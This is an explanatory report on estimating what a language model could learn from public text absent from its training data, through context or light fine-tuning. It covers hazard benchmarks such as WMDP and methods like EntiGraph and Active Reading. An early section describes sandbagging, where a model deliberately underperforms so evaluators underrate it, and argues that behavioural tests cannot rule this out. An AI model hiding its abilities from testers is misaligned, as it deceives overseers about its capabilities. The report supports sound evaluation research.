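# Bounding what a language model could learn from public text it was never trained on

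## What is being bounded, and why does an ordinary test score not do it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from very large collections of text, much of it from the public internet. Developers and outside researchers test these models before release, partly to find out whether one could help somebody do serious harm with, for example, a biological virus or malicious software. These tests measure what a model can do at the time, not what it could do later if somebody gave it public papers that its training data lacked, or spent an afternoon training it further on them.

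*Unseen text* is public text that was not in a model's training data. A model's *acquirable capability* is the best performance it could reach with a given body of unseen text and a given budget. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers try to bound it. A *lower bound* is a level the model has been shown to reach in some trial. An *upper bound* is a level the model cannot exceed by any method within the budget. The main difficulty is that experiments readily provide lower bounds but cannot provide upper bounds on their own.

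### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are called *weights*, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the output improves. *Pretraining* is the first and most expensive stage, in which the model processes enormous amounts of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

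The *training cutoff* is the date after which the developer added no more text to a model's pretraining data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a training cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026, so text that first appeared between those dates was already unseen when the model was released. Text can also be unseen because the developer's collection missed it, or because the developer deliberately removed it, a practice called *data filtering*.

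A finished model can take in new text without any change to its weights. The *context window* is the amount of text a model can take in at once, including the user's question and any accompanying documents. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens (words or fragments of words) for Claude Fable 5.2, enough for several long books. In *retrieval*, software fetches relevant passages from the web or a private database and places them in that window. A *closed-book test* requires the model to answer from its weights alone, while an *open-book test* supplies the relevant text or lets the model look it up.

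The other route is to change the weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training on additional data after pretraining, and *light fine-tuning* is fine-tuning that uses a small fraction of the original training compute. *Low-rank fine-tuning*, or LoRA, is a popular way to train fewer numbers. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes it as approximating the change to an m-by-n weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, one m by r and the other r by n, with r much smaller than either m or n. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and r = 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good outputs, which requires a way of scoring attempts but no text containing the answers.

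### Three models with the same low score

Suppose three models take a closed-book test on a hazardous subject and all score at about chance level. The first has learned the material but deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The second has also learned it, but the testers prompted it poorly. The third hasn't learned the material but could.

Drawing out an ability that a model already has is called *elicitation*. Poor elicitation is common and can greatly lower a test score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. A different team then put the same model, with unchanged weights, inside better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when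 allowed several. The original 5% looked like a lack of ability but was a failure of elicitation.

Better prompting might expose a badly tested model, but it won't help an ignorant one, because no prompt can draw out a fact the model doesn't have. The ignorant model needs *teaching*, which is training that gives a model knowledge or skill it lacked. (Putting the text in its context window may work just as well for the purpose at hand, but it teaches the model nothing lasting.) A developer who only tries better prompts and sees no improvement may conclude that the model is safe, even though that check addresses only one of the three explanations.

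More generally, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that people present benchmark scores as direct measurements, but treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about capability is only a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited that capability.

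### A definition, and why trials give only one side of it

Write M for the model, T for the body of unseen text and B for the budget, which may count tokens, computation, money or all of them. Fix a test, and let S be the score on it. Then

A(M, T, B) = the maximum of S(p(M, T)) over all procedures p that cost no more than B.

A procedure here is anything one might do with the model and the text: paste the text into the context window, let the model search it, fine-tune on it, fine-tune and then search, or do nothing. Doing nothing uses none of the budget, so A is never lower than the closed-book score. Increasing the budget never lowers A. T must not contain the test's answer key, or the definition becomes trivial.

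Without sampling noise, every procedure tried yields a score no greater than A, so the best of fifty is still no greater than A. With noise, the best of fifty scores will tend to overstate the winning procedure's performance, and a valid lower bound requires testing the winner on fresh questions. An upper bound U is a much stronger claim, because S(p(M, T)) must be at most U for *every* feasible p, including the ones nobody has thought of. Establishing it requires an argument about the untried procedures, which a long list of failed attempts doesn't provide.

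Such arguments exist in easy cases. If the answers to a test are random strings, unrelated to anything in the model's weights or in T, then no procedure beats guessing on average, however large the budget. But this argument gives no bound in the interesting case, where T contains the relevant knowledge.

Barnett and Thiergart hold that current methods cannot produce upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything a model can do. They add that a model may be partly competent at several components of a dangerous task and pick up the missing ones from material in its context, and that it is hard to predict when this will work. This problem applies directly to unseen text. Their position allows a narrow exception for misuse by people, since evaluators need not find the true maximum if they are reliably better than the attackers at finding dangerous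 uses. That claim compares rival teams instead of covering all procedures, and evaluators can gather evidence on it, but it gets much weaker once attackers also have the weights.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a formal argument for the same asymmetry, describing an agent by which inputs it can tell apart. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can treat some inputs it can distinguish as the same and answer as a cruder model would, without the evaluator noticing. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart cannot pretend that it can, because it must answer both the same way, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will notice if it tries both. Testing therefore establishes a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound, and anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model is cooperating. The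 theorem covers only the drawing of distinctions, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient, and it assumes that the model can compute the answers a cruder model would give.

Even if a model cooperates fully with a test, its score does not bound the capability it could acquire. Mahran notes that if we take the agent to be the bare model, a prompt or a document is just another input, while fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different agent. Failure on a test today, even with full cooperation, is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do after someone else fine-tunes it.

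The size of B still has to be chosen. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says evaluators should spend an effort comparable to what a motivated bad actor would. It also says that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, and that how much effort is appropriate is an open question. A bound therefore means very little unless the budget is stated with it.

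### One example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A tester writes 1,000 four-choice questions about papers published after a model's training cutoff. The last column of the table corrects for guessing. If the model can correctly answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

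| Condition (invented) | Score | Share known, if the rest are guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 25% | 0% |
| Closed-book test | 27% | 3% |
| Closed-book test after light fine-tuning on the papers | 41% | 21% |
| Open-book test | 78% | 71% |

The 25% is only the zero point of the scale. It is the right zero point if the wrong answers are as tempting as the right one, but on real tests they often aren't.

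With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the closed-book score is about 1.4 percentage points, so a score of 27% is compatible with the model knowing nothing. The score rules out a model that knows most of the answers and gives them when asked this way, but it doesn't rule out any of the three explanations for a low score.

The 78% shows that the model can use the papers when it is given the right page. Anyone who predicted from the 27% that the model would be useless on the subject was wrong. The score doesn't show that the model could find the right page unaided, which matters if the tester selected the passages, or that it could combine facts from twenty papers into a plan. The model might also score 90% with better prompting.

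The 41% is too far above chance to be luck, so this fine-tuning run had some effect. We can't tell from the score whether the run taught the model new facts or made it better at recalling facts it already had. The score also isn't an upper limit on what fine-tuning could do, because another run might use more passes over the text or better settings. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* reviews findings that LoRA is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to such settings, especially the learning rate, so a disappointing result may come from one badly chosen setting.

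A is at least 78% if the budget allows the model to consult the papers during the test. If the model must answer without them, the best lower bound is 41%. None of the numbers in the table is an upper bound.

A *comparison model* would help in interpreting the 41%. It is built the same way as the model under study, except that its training included or left out the text in question. If a comparison model with the papers in its pretraining scores 60% closed-book (also an invented figure), then light fine-tuning has closed 14 of the 33 points between the two models. The *recovery cost* is the tokens, computation or money needed to close the rest. The comparison model's score is a meaningful target, but it isn't a ceiling either, since the open-book score is already well above it.

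Comparison models are expensive because someone has to pretrain at least two models from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this to study data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Each of their models had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs was $476,000. An outside evaluator of a commercial model usually won't have a comparison model for it.

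### WMDP, the usual test, and its flaws

Much of the research on this question measures S with one public benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) spent more than $200,000 building it, as they report in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Specialists in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote the four-choice questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. One version of the paper lists 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on *unlearning* (changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge), lists the sizes now in use: 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

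The questions are a "proxy" because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous. They instead cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of hazardous knowledge, and the makers removed sensitive and export-controlled material. Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, interpret biology benchmarks the same way. However, a low score is no longer reassuring once later learning counts, and Li and colleagues themselves note that users may restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning.

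Ho and Berg also find the WMDP questions quiz-like and, by mid-2025, close to saturated, meaning that leading models had little room left to improve. This makes WMDP poor for ranking the best models. Saturation matters less in experiments on unlearning or filtering, where scores start low and the researcher wants to see whether they rise.

The multiple-choice format is a bigger problem for those experiments. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, against 25% for guessing. When they gave three open-weight models the four choices *without the question*, the models scored between 50% and 55%. A rise from 27% to 41% on such a test could mean a model has learned some biology, or just that it has become better at spotting which answer looks right.

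To fix this, they made two stricter versions. For the first, WMDP-Bio Robust, they deleted the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the choices alone, which left 868. This helps a lot but doesn't fully solve the problem. By calculation from the published scores, the three models would still get roughly 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining questions right from the choices alone, and a model that wasn't used in the selection might do better. Some of the deleted questions may also have been good ones, since a model with real knowledge can sometimes recognise the only true statement among four.

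The second version, Verified Cloze, has 1,076 fill-in questions, which the model sees without the answer choices. The other 197 questions are left out because they make no sense in this form, for example those with "both A and C" as an option. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, corrects for the answer's length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Because the model can't compare the options with each other, it can't use most of the shortcuts, and random guessing would still score 25%. However, a model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the benchmark's wording of it.

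Scores depend considerably on the version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 53% on the full biology set, 43% on Robust and 36% on Cloze. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 72%, 65% and 46%. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests seems to have had little effect on the unfiltered model's Robust score, since extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised it by only about two points.

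### Who needs a bound

The need is most pressing for developers who release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall such a model after release. People will be able to train it using any fine-tuning method or paper that appears later. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a provider should do its elicitation testing before an open-weight release, because it will have no control afterwards, and should publish the result as a lower bound together with the test conditions. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much margin a developer should add to the lower bound.

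Developers who filter their training data to keep some knowledge out of a model specifically want to know how hard it would be for someone else to put that knowledge back. A low closed-book score shows only that the filter had worked when training ended. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models with fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that such attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case.

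For a model that can search the web, the closed-book score describes a system that users never encounter. In the invented example, someone evaluating such a model should start from the 78% and ask how often the search tool would find the right page. A high open-book score doesn't by itself show how much the model adds, because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person could use the same search tool without the model. Measuring the model's contribution requires a separate comparison with a person working without it.

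## What can a model do with unfamiliar text placed in its context?

The cheapest way to give a model unseen text is to put it in the context window. This requires no training and costs no more than a long prompt, and anyone who can use the model can do it. Measuring how much the text helped is harder, because the model may already have known some of it, and because finding the right page and using it are different skills.

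### Building an open-book test

A tester first needs text that the model hasn't seen. For CL-bench, a benchmark of learning from context, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had specialists invent material, such as the laws and precedents of a fictional country; alter real material, such as a scientific definition; and collect niche or very recent documents, such as new product manuals. Invented text is sure to be new, but it isn't the public text that a real user would supply. With altered text, the model also has to follow what it is given even where that contradicts its training. Recent documents come closest to the real case but are the hardest to certify as new, because a paper that appeared after the training cutoff may repeat results from an earlier preprint or talk.

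A publication date is therefore not enough, so the tester also runs a closed-book control, asking the same questions without the text. On CL-bench the solve rate without the context was under 1%, which shows that the tasks depend on it. The result is weaker evidence that the model knew none of the material, because a CL-bench task counts as solved only if the answer meets every grading criterion. A model could know half of a subject and still solve nothing. Testers also need to rerun the control for each new model, because CL-bench is public and a later model may have trained on its contexts.

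The tester then supplies the exact passage that the question needs and scores the model again. The difference between this score and the closed-book score is what the model gained from the text without searching. CL-bench supplies the text in every task. Dou and colleagues object to benchmarks in which the model fetches its own material, because a failure could come from a bad search or from an inability to learn from what the model found.

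Whoever chose the passage knew the question and usually the answer. The score is therefore a lower bound on the capability a model could acquire only if a user could choose the same passage without knowing either.

That is the reason for the last step, in which the model must find the passage among others. Let c be the closed-book score, u the score with the right page supplied, and f the share of questions for which the model finds that page. If wrong pages do no harm, and the questions with hard-to-find pages are no harder to answer than the rest, then

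expected score = f·u + (1 − f)·c.

With the invented scores used earlier (27% closed-book and 78% with the page supplied), a model that found the right page half the time would score about 53%. Both assumptions are doubtful in practice, so it is better to directly measure the model's score when it searches, and use the formula to see how much of the shortfall comes from searching.

### One grammar book

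An early test of this kind used Kalamang, a newly documented language almost absent from the web. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2024), Tanzer and colleagues tested how well models could translate between Kalamang and English when given a 500-page grammar of the language. The models did much better with the book than without it, which suggested that a model could learn a language from a linguist's description.

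A grammar book contains both explanations and translated example sentences, but the original study did not separate them. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated them by hand in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. They also merged the two original test sets, each of only 50 short, easy sentences. The table gives their results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, measured in chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its words and short runs of characters overlap with those of a reference translation.

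| Material in the prompt | Approximate tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Example sentences and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word analysis | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Short prompt built from example sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

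For translation into English, the examples alone did as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book beat the best version of the full set of examples by 0.7 points, which was not a significant difference. The explanations alone roughly doubled the score the model got with no material, but they added almost nothing once it had the examples. In Nepali and Guarani, which models have seen a little of, the example sentences beat the full book by up to 4 points.

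So the jump from 11 to 34 is real, but it is poor evidence that the model learned grammar from a textbook. It could have reached most of that score by imitating translated sentences. (A small translation model that Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned on those sentences came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the book when translating into Kalamang.)

Another task depended more directly on grammar. The model had to pick the original Kalamang sentence over a version with its words out of order. It scored up to 8 percentage points higher when given a list of the language's grammatical features, such as its word-order rules, than when given the whole book. The model could evidently use grammatical information when it came in a convenient form. All these results are for a model from 2024, and a later one may get more out of the explanations.

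### CL-bench

CL-bench, which Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University released in February 2026, covers far more than translation. It has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 yes-or-no grading criteria. Writing a context and its tasks took specialists about 20 hours on average. About half the tasks come in sequences where a later task depends on the solution to an earlier one. The input averages 10,400 tokens, a small fraction of a modern context window.

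| Category | What the context contains | Tasks | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Specialist knowledge, such as a fictional legal system or a new financial instrument | 663 | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | A formal system, such as a new game or programming language | 566 | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | A procedure, such as a product manual or workflow | 471 | 23.8% |
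| Empirical discovery and simulation | Data with an unstated pattern, or a simulated environment | 199 | 18.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models that Dou and colleagues tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks, while the average was 17.2%. Every model did worst on the tasks that required working out a law from data, where the average was about 12%.

These percentages look very low partly because a task has 16.6 criteria on average, and missing one means failing the task. If a model met each criterion independently with probability p, it would solve a typical task with probability p^16.6, so it would need to meet about 96% of the criteria to solve half the tasks. Grading mistakes add up in the same way. A grader that wrongly failed 1% of the criteria an answer had met would reject about 15% of perfect answers. GPT-5.1 did the grading, and Dou and colleagues report that two other models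 agreed with it more than 90% of the time, as did human annotators on a sample of 100 answers. That agreement is decent but leaves room for an error of several points in the solve rate.

Most of the failures came from how models handled the context. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misapplied something in it, and 35% broke a formatting instruction (one answer can do all three). Stronger models tended to ignore the context less often, but for all ten models, at least 60% of failed answers misapplied something in it. In one task, the context was the manual for a fictional drone delivery system, and the user demanded a launch with a function that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use that function, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual requires, as well as the specific drone and destination. The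 answer met two of the four criteria.

Near misses are common. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1, at a medium reasoning setting, solved 22.6% of tasks but met 76% of the individual criteria. It failed 281 tasks by a single criterion. Counting those as solved would bring its score to about 37%. Zhong and colleagues also sorted the criteria by what they test. At least 55% concern local rules about how to answer, such as a required warning label or an order of steps, and only 23% clearly concern the facts in the answer. (Their two classifiers disagreed about the rest.)

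CL-bench therefore doesn't show that a model learns only a quarter of what it reads. A user can often add a missing label to an otherwise correct answer, so the strict score is too harsh on that kind of omission. It is about right for a plan that leaves out a necessary step, because the plan may be useless to someone who doesn't know the step is missing.

### Where scores stand now

In July 2026, Zhong and colleagues reported 28.1% on CL-bench, the best result up to then. They had GPT-5.1 list the rules in the context, draft an answer, then check the draft against the list and repair it. GPT-5.1 is now an old model, so 28.1% is a poor guide to what the strongest current models would score.

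*Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion benchmark of 405 tasks about group chats, activity logs and other messy personal material. Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6-Luna solved an average of 14.6% of the tasks when they answered directly, and 21.0% with a method that first turns the request into a checklist and a set of questions about the context. None of the four models was from Anthropic or Google, and summarising a group chat is quite different from learning a technical subject.

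Another long-document test suggests that such scores can rise quickly. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) measures whether AI agents follow long company policies while they work. No model scored above 25% when the benchmark came out in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 then reached 36.2%, and a later leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3% and Grok 4.7 at 44%. Some of that improvement probably carries over to CL-bench, though newer models don't always do better there. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 18.1%, well below GPT-5.1.

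### Finding an answer and learning a method

To answer "Which function requests airspace clearance?", the model only needs to find the line in the drone manual that states the answer and copy it. To write a flight plan for a particular drone, cargo and weather, it must collect rules from several modules, identify which ones apply, and combine them for a case the manual never describes.

Models can now commonly find answers stated in a text, but this predicts little about how they do on the harder kind of task. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its small open-weight model scored 99.0 on finding facts planted in a million tokens of text, but 12.2 on CL-bench. A rival model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored slightly lower on planted facts (94.3) and higher on CL-bench (15.5). Larger models show a similar gap. GPT-5.2 scored 83% on Letta's *Context-Bench*, which tests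 whether an agent can retrieve and reason about information in files.

The size of these gaps is only a rough guide, since CL-bench's all-or-nothing scoring would depress any model's result. Comparisons within CL-bench avoid that problem. Two of its subcategories involve law. In one, the context resembles a reference manual, and the model must find and apply explicit provisions. All ten models solved more than 29% of those tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. In the other, the model must advise on a complicated dispute by weighing evidence and reasoning from principles. Models did substantially worse on these tasks, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max dropped by more than 25 points. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the subject and the scoring are the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a related pattern among models such as GPT-5.4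 and Claude Opus 4.6. Several did well on simple long-context tasks but much worse as the tasks became harder.

This limits what an open-book quiz can establish, including those that researchers have run on models with filtered training data. If a model answers multiple-choice questions about virology correctly with the papers in front of it, then the papers contain the answers and the model can find them. Testing whether the model could also plan or troubleshoot an unfamiliar procedure from the same papers requires tasks whose answers the papers don't state. A model that applies a method correctly must have picked up the relevant parts of the text, so it is safer to infer that a model can find information because it can apply it than to infer the reverse.

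### Why an open-book score is still a lower bound

An open-book score comes from one way of using the text, and the Kalamang results show how much another way can add. The 800-token prompt contained nothing that wasn't in the book, yet it beat the whole book by 4.5 points for translation into Kalamang. Someone who had tried only the whole book would have set the lower bound too low. (Into English the short prompt did one point worse, so selection doesn't always help.)

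A larger context window lets the user add more text. When Aycock and colleagues added 400 more translated sentences to the book, the score for translating into Kalamang rose from 34.4 to 43.7. But models solved fewer CL-bench tasks as the input grew longer. Having more text available can't lower the best achievable score, because the user can leave some out, but pasting it all in may be a bad way to use it.

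More reasoning before answering has mixed effects. Raising GPT-5.1 from low to high reasoning effort increased its CL-bench score from 21.2% to 23.7%, while GPT-5.2 did no better or got worse on several subcategories. On *HANDBOOK.md*, extra effort raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3 points, didn't change GPT-5.5's, and lowered GLM 5.2's by nearly 3 points.

Repeated attempts also help. On the coding tasks in *SWE-Nexus* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 37.8% in one attempt and 45.0% with four. If its chance of success had been 37.8% on every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 85%, so most of its failures were not due to chance. The extra successes are less useful to someone who can't tell which attempt worked. A user can often check code by running a test, but has no such check for an untested laboratory protocol.

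Some agents stop too early. In *OpenFrontiers* (2026), agents had three hours to solve each of 40 research problems that people had already solved, and many gave up within minutes. When the software kept resuming the session and showing the remaining budget, GPT-6.1-sol solved 7 problems instead of 2, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 4 instead of none.

Using more tokens does not guarantee a score closer to the maximum. One method that Qi and colleagues compared, Ctx2Skill, has copies of a model set each other exercises on the context and uses 2.4 to 3.1 million tokens per task. Their own method used 4 to 5% as many tokens and solved more tasks with all four models. A tester who had used the whole budget on Ctx2Skill would have gotten a lower score, with no sign that a better procedure existed.

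Training can raise open-book scores too. Dou and colleagues suggest training models on documents paired with tasks that require those documents, and OpenAI included web browsing when it trained one of its models for a worst-case test. A model that reads or searches better could then get more out of papers written after its training.

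## How much does a model learn when it is trained on the text?

Training stores knowledge in a model's weights, where the model can use it without the text. A model loses the contents of its context window when the session ends, and even a large window won't hold the literature of a whole field. How much a model learns from training depends heavily on how the trainer prepares the text. In one experiment, a small model trained on a set of documents answered 16% of the questions about them, while the same model trained on rewritten versions answered 66%. An evaluator who had tried only the original documents would have concluded that the model couldn't learn most of the material.

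The experiments below use harmless subjects, such as short stories, company accounts and made-up languages.

### Why the original text teaches so little

The obvious method is *continued pretraining*, in which the model is trained to predict the next token of the new documents, as it was in pretraining. This works for large collections but usually works poorly for small ones. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model must see a fact presented in hundreds to thousands of different ways to learn it. The web easily provides that many for a standard subject such as linear algebra, through lecture notes, forum answers and code, but a fact in a new paper may appear only once.

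Training on the same page repeatedly makes the model better at predicting those particular sentences, but it may still be unable to use the facts in any other form. For example, a model trained on "Mary is Tom's mother" often can't answer "Who is Mary's son?", a failure known as the *reversal curse*.

### Turning 1.3 million tokens into 455 million

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues proposed having a language model rewrite the small collection into a much larger and more varied one, then training on that. They tested their rewriting method, EntiGraph, on 265 articles and short books, mostly a few thousand words long, which came with multiple-choice reading questions.

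First, GPT-4 Turbo reads an article and lists the people, places, objects and concepts in it. For a science-fiction story about hauling an asteroid to a wedding, the list might include the hauler, his rivals, the bride and the asteroid. GPT-4 Turbo then gets the article again with two items from the list. It retells the article twice, emphasizing a different item each time, and discusses how the two interact. It does this for every pair and for some groups of three. An article with 30 items has 435 pairs, so the text grows quickly. The 1.3 million original tokens became 455 million.

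Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on two passes through the new text. About a tenth of the training batches came from general web text, so that the model wouldn't forget what it already knew. The run took about 41 hours on one machine with eight H100 chips. It used roughly a billion tokens, against some 15 trillion for Llama 3's pretraining, so it easily counts as light fine-tuning. (This leaves out the cost of having GPT-4 Turbo write the text.)

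The test had 4,609 four-choice questions, each naming the article and its author.

| Model and condition | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, closed-book | 39.49% |
| Same, after training on the original text | Below 39.49% |
| Same, after training on the EntiGraph text | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 60.35% |
| EntiGraph-trained model with retrieval | 62.60% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 51.30% |
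| GPT-4 with the right article supplied | 86.09% |

Correcting for guessing in the same way as before, the share of answers the model knew rose from about 19% to 42%.

Training on the original text made the model slightly worse, even though Yang and colleagues had tuned the number of passes and the amount of general web text mixed in. They suggest that the narrow material damaged the model's general command of English, and that the model learned little from seeing each fact worded only one way.

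Simple paraphrasing worked better than that, but still poorly. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote each article repeatedly in easy, ordinary and difficult English. The score rose much more slowly per token than with EntiGraph, and Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens. Turning the articles into questions and answers worked about as well as EntiGraph, but producing just 28 million tokens cost more than $5,000 because the model had to process a lot of text for each short question it generated.

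Retrieval still beat training, raising the untrained model's score by 20.86 points, compared with 16.73 (80% as much) for EntiGraph training. The two together beat retrieval alone by only 2.25 points. The search software placed the right article among its top results for 99.63% of the questions, so failed searches can't explain many of the remaining errors. GPT-4's score of 86% suggests that the main limit was the 8-billion-weight model's reading comprehension.

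The articles may not have been unseen text. Yang and colleagues argue that the collection is obscure, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 30 points higher when given the articles. This shows that the models hadn't learned the articles thoroughly, but some of the articles may still have been in their pretraining data. Llama's starting score of 39%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing, could come from such exposure or from questions whose answers are easy to guess.

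### Did the knowledge come from the articles or from GPT-4?

GPT-4 Turbo is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, so its rewrites could have passed on its own knowledge as well as the content of the articles. The trained model's closed-book score was higher than GPT-4's, so that knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though it may have contributed.

Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, tested this more directly by having Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model being trained, do the rewriting. The scores were lower at every amount of text, so a stronger writer helps. But they rose at the same rate with each doubling of the text, showed no sign of levelling off at 334 million tokens, and ended above GPT-4 Turbo's closed-book score. Most of the benefit seems to come from having the material in many forms, and someone without access to a leading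 model could get much of it.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. Yang reports that the researchers labelled 150 sentences from the GPT-4 Turbo text themselves. About half were interpretation, with no clear right or wrong. The articles supported 94.4% of the rest (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%). The researchers expect more invented claims when the source is, for example, a complex research paper.

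A second test used more technical material, the transcripts of 15 lectures on topics such as data science and machine learning (124,000 tokens). EntiGraph training raised the score on the course exams from 48.26% to 53.87%. The gain was much smaller than on the stories, though there was also much less rewritten text, at most 32 million tokens.

### Letting the model decide how to study

EntiGraph applies the same procedure to every document. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model choose the procedure. The model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, inventing analogies, linking a new fact to a familiar one or quizzing itself. It then applies each strategy separately, and the collected outputs become the training text. In a task-specific version, the prompt also describes the kind of test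 to expect, and the model starts by generating questions that might be on it.

Lin and colleagues compared this with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, generating about 4 billion words for each rewriting method. SimpleWikiQA is their set of 3,449 questions from the SimpleQA benchmark about obscure facts found in Wikipedia. FinanceBench is a set of questions about companies' financial filings, and some of the questions only require finding a stated fact.

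| Training or condition | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, all | FinanceBench, stated facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 7.42% | 6.00% | 3.93% |
| Original text, repeated | 15.92% | 10.49% | 18.43% |
| Paraphrases | 25.74% | 17.64% | 43.87% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.87% | 17.16% | 44.23% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.33% | 26.83% | 66.18% |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.25% | 25.16% | 61.49% |
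| No further training, document supplied | 65.85% | 44.36% | 84.71% |

Lin and colleagues report gains over plain fine-tuning of 313% on SimpleWikiQA and 160% on FinanceBench. These relative gains are so high partly because plain fine-tuning did badly, but 50 percentage points is still a large difference to get from changing how the text was written.

The paper describes the score with the document supplied as an upper bound. It isn't one in the sense used here, because the trained model scored slightly higher, at 66.25%. The difference is well within the noise, but a real upper bound would hold regardless of chance. The far larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 90.55% with the same documents.

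On FinanceBench as a whole, the trained model still did far worse than the one given the document. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to questions that need reasoning as well as recall, which fits the earlier distinction between finding an answer and applying a method.

Active Reading may have done so much better than generated questions because its text was more varied, with fewer repeated phrases between different versions of the same document. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the paraphrase results in both experiments. Coverage of the facts does not seem to explain the difference. When Lin and colleagues checked a sample of 100 test questions, the generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the answers than Active Reading did.

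Text from a stronger model wasn't necessary here either. The 8-billion-weight model scored 66.25% after training on text it had generated itself and 62.26% after training on text from the 70-billion-weight model. Lin and colleagues speculate that a model learns best from text close to its own level.

SimpleWikiQA does not test unseen text. Lin and colleagues chose Wikipedia knowing that every mainstream model had already been trained on its articles several times, so some of the gain may come from eliciting half-learned facts rather than teaching new ones. They also did not compare Active Reading directly with EntiGraph, on the grounds that generated questions had already outperformed EntiGraph.

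### Mixing old text back in

Trainers usually mix some general text into fine-tuning, a practice called *replay*, to stop the model forgetting what it learned earlier. More recent work suggests that replay also helps the model learn the new material.

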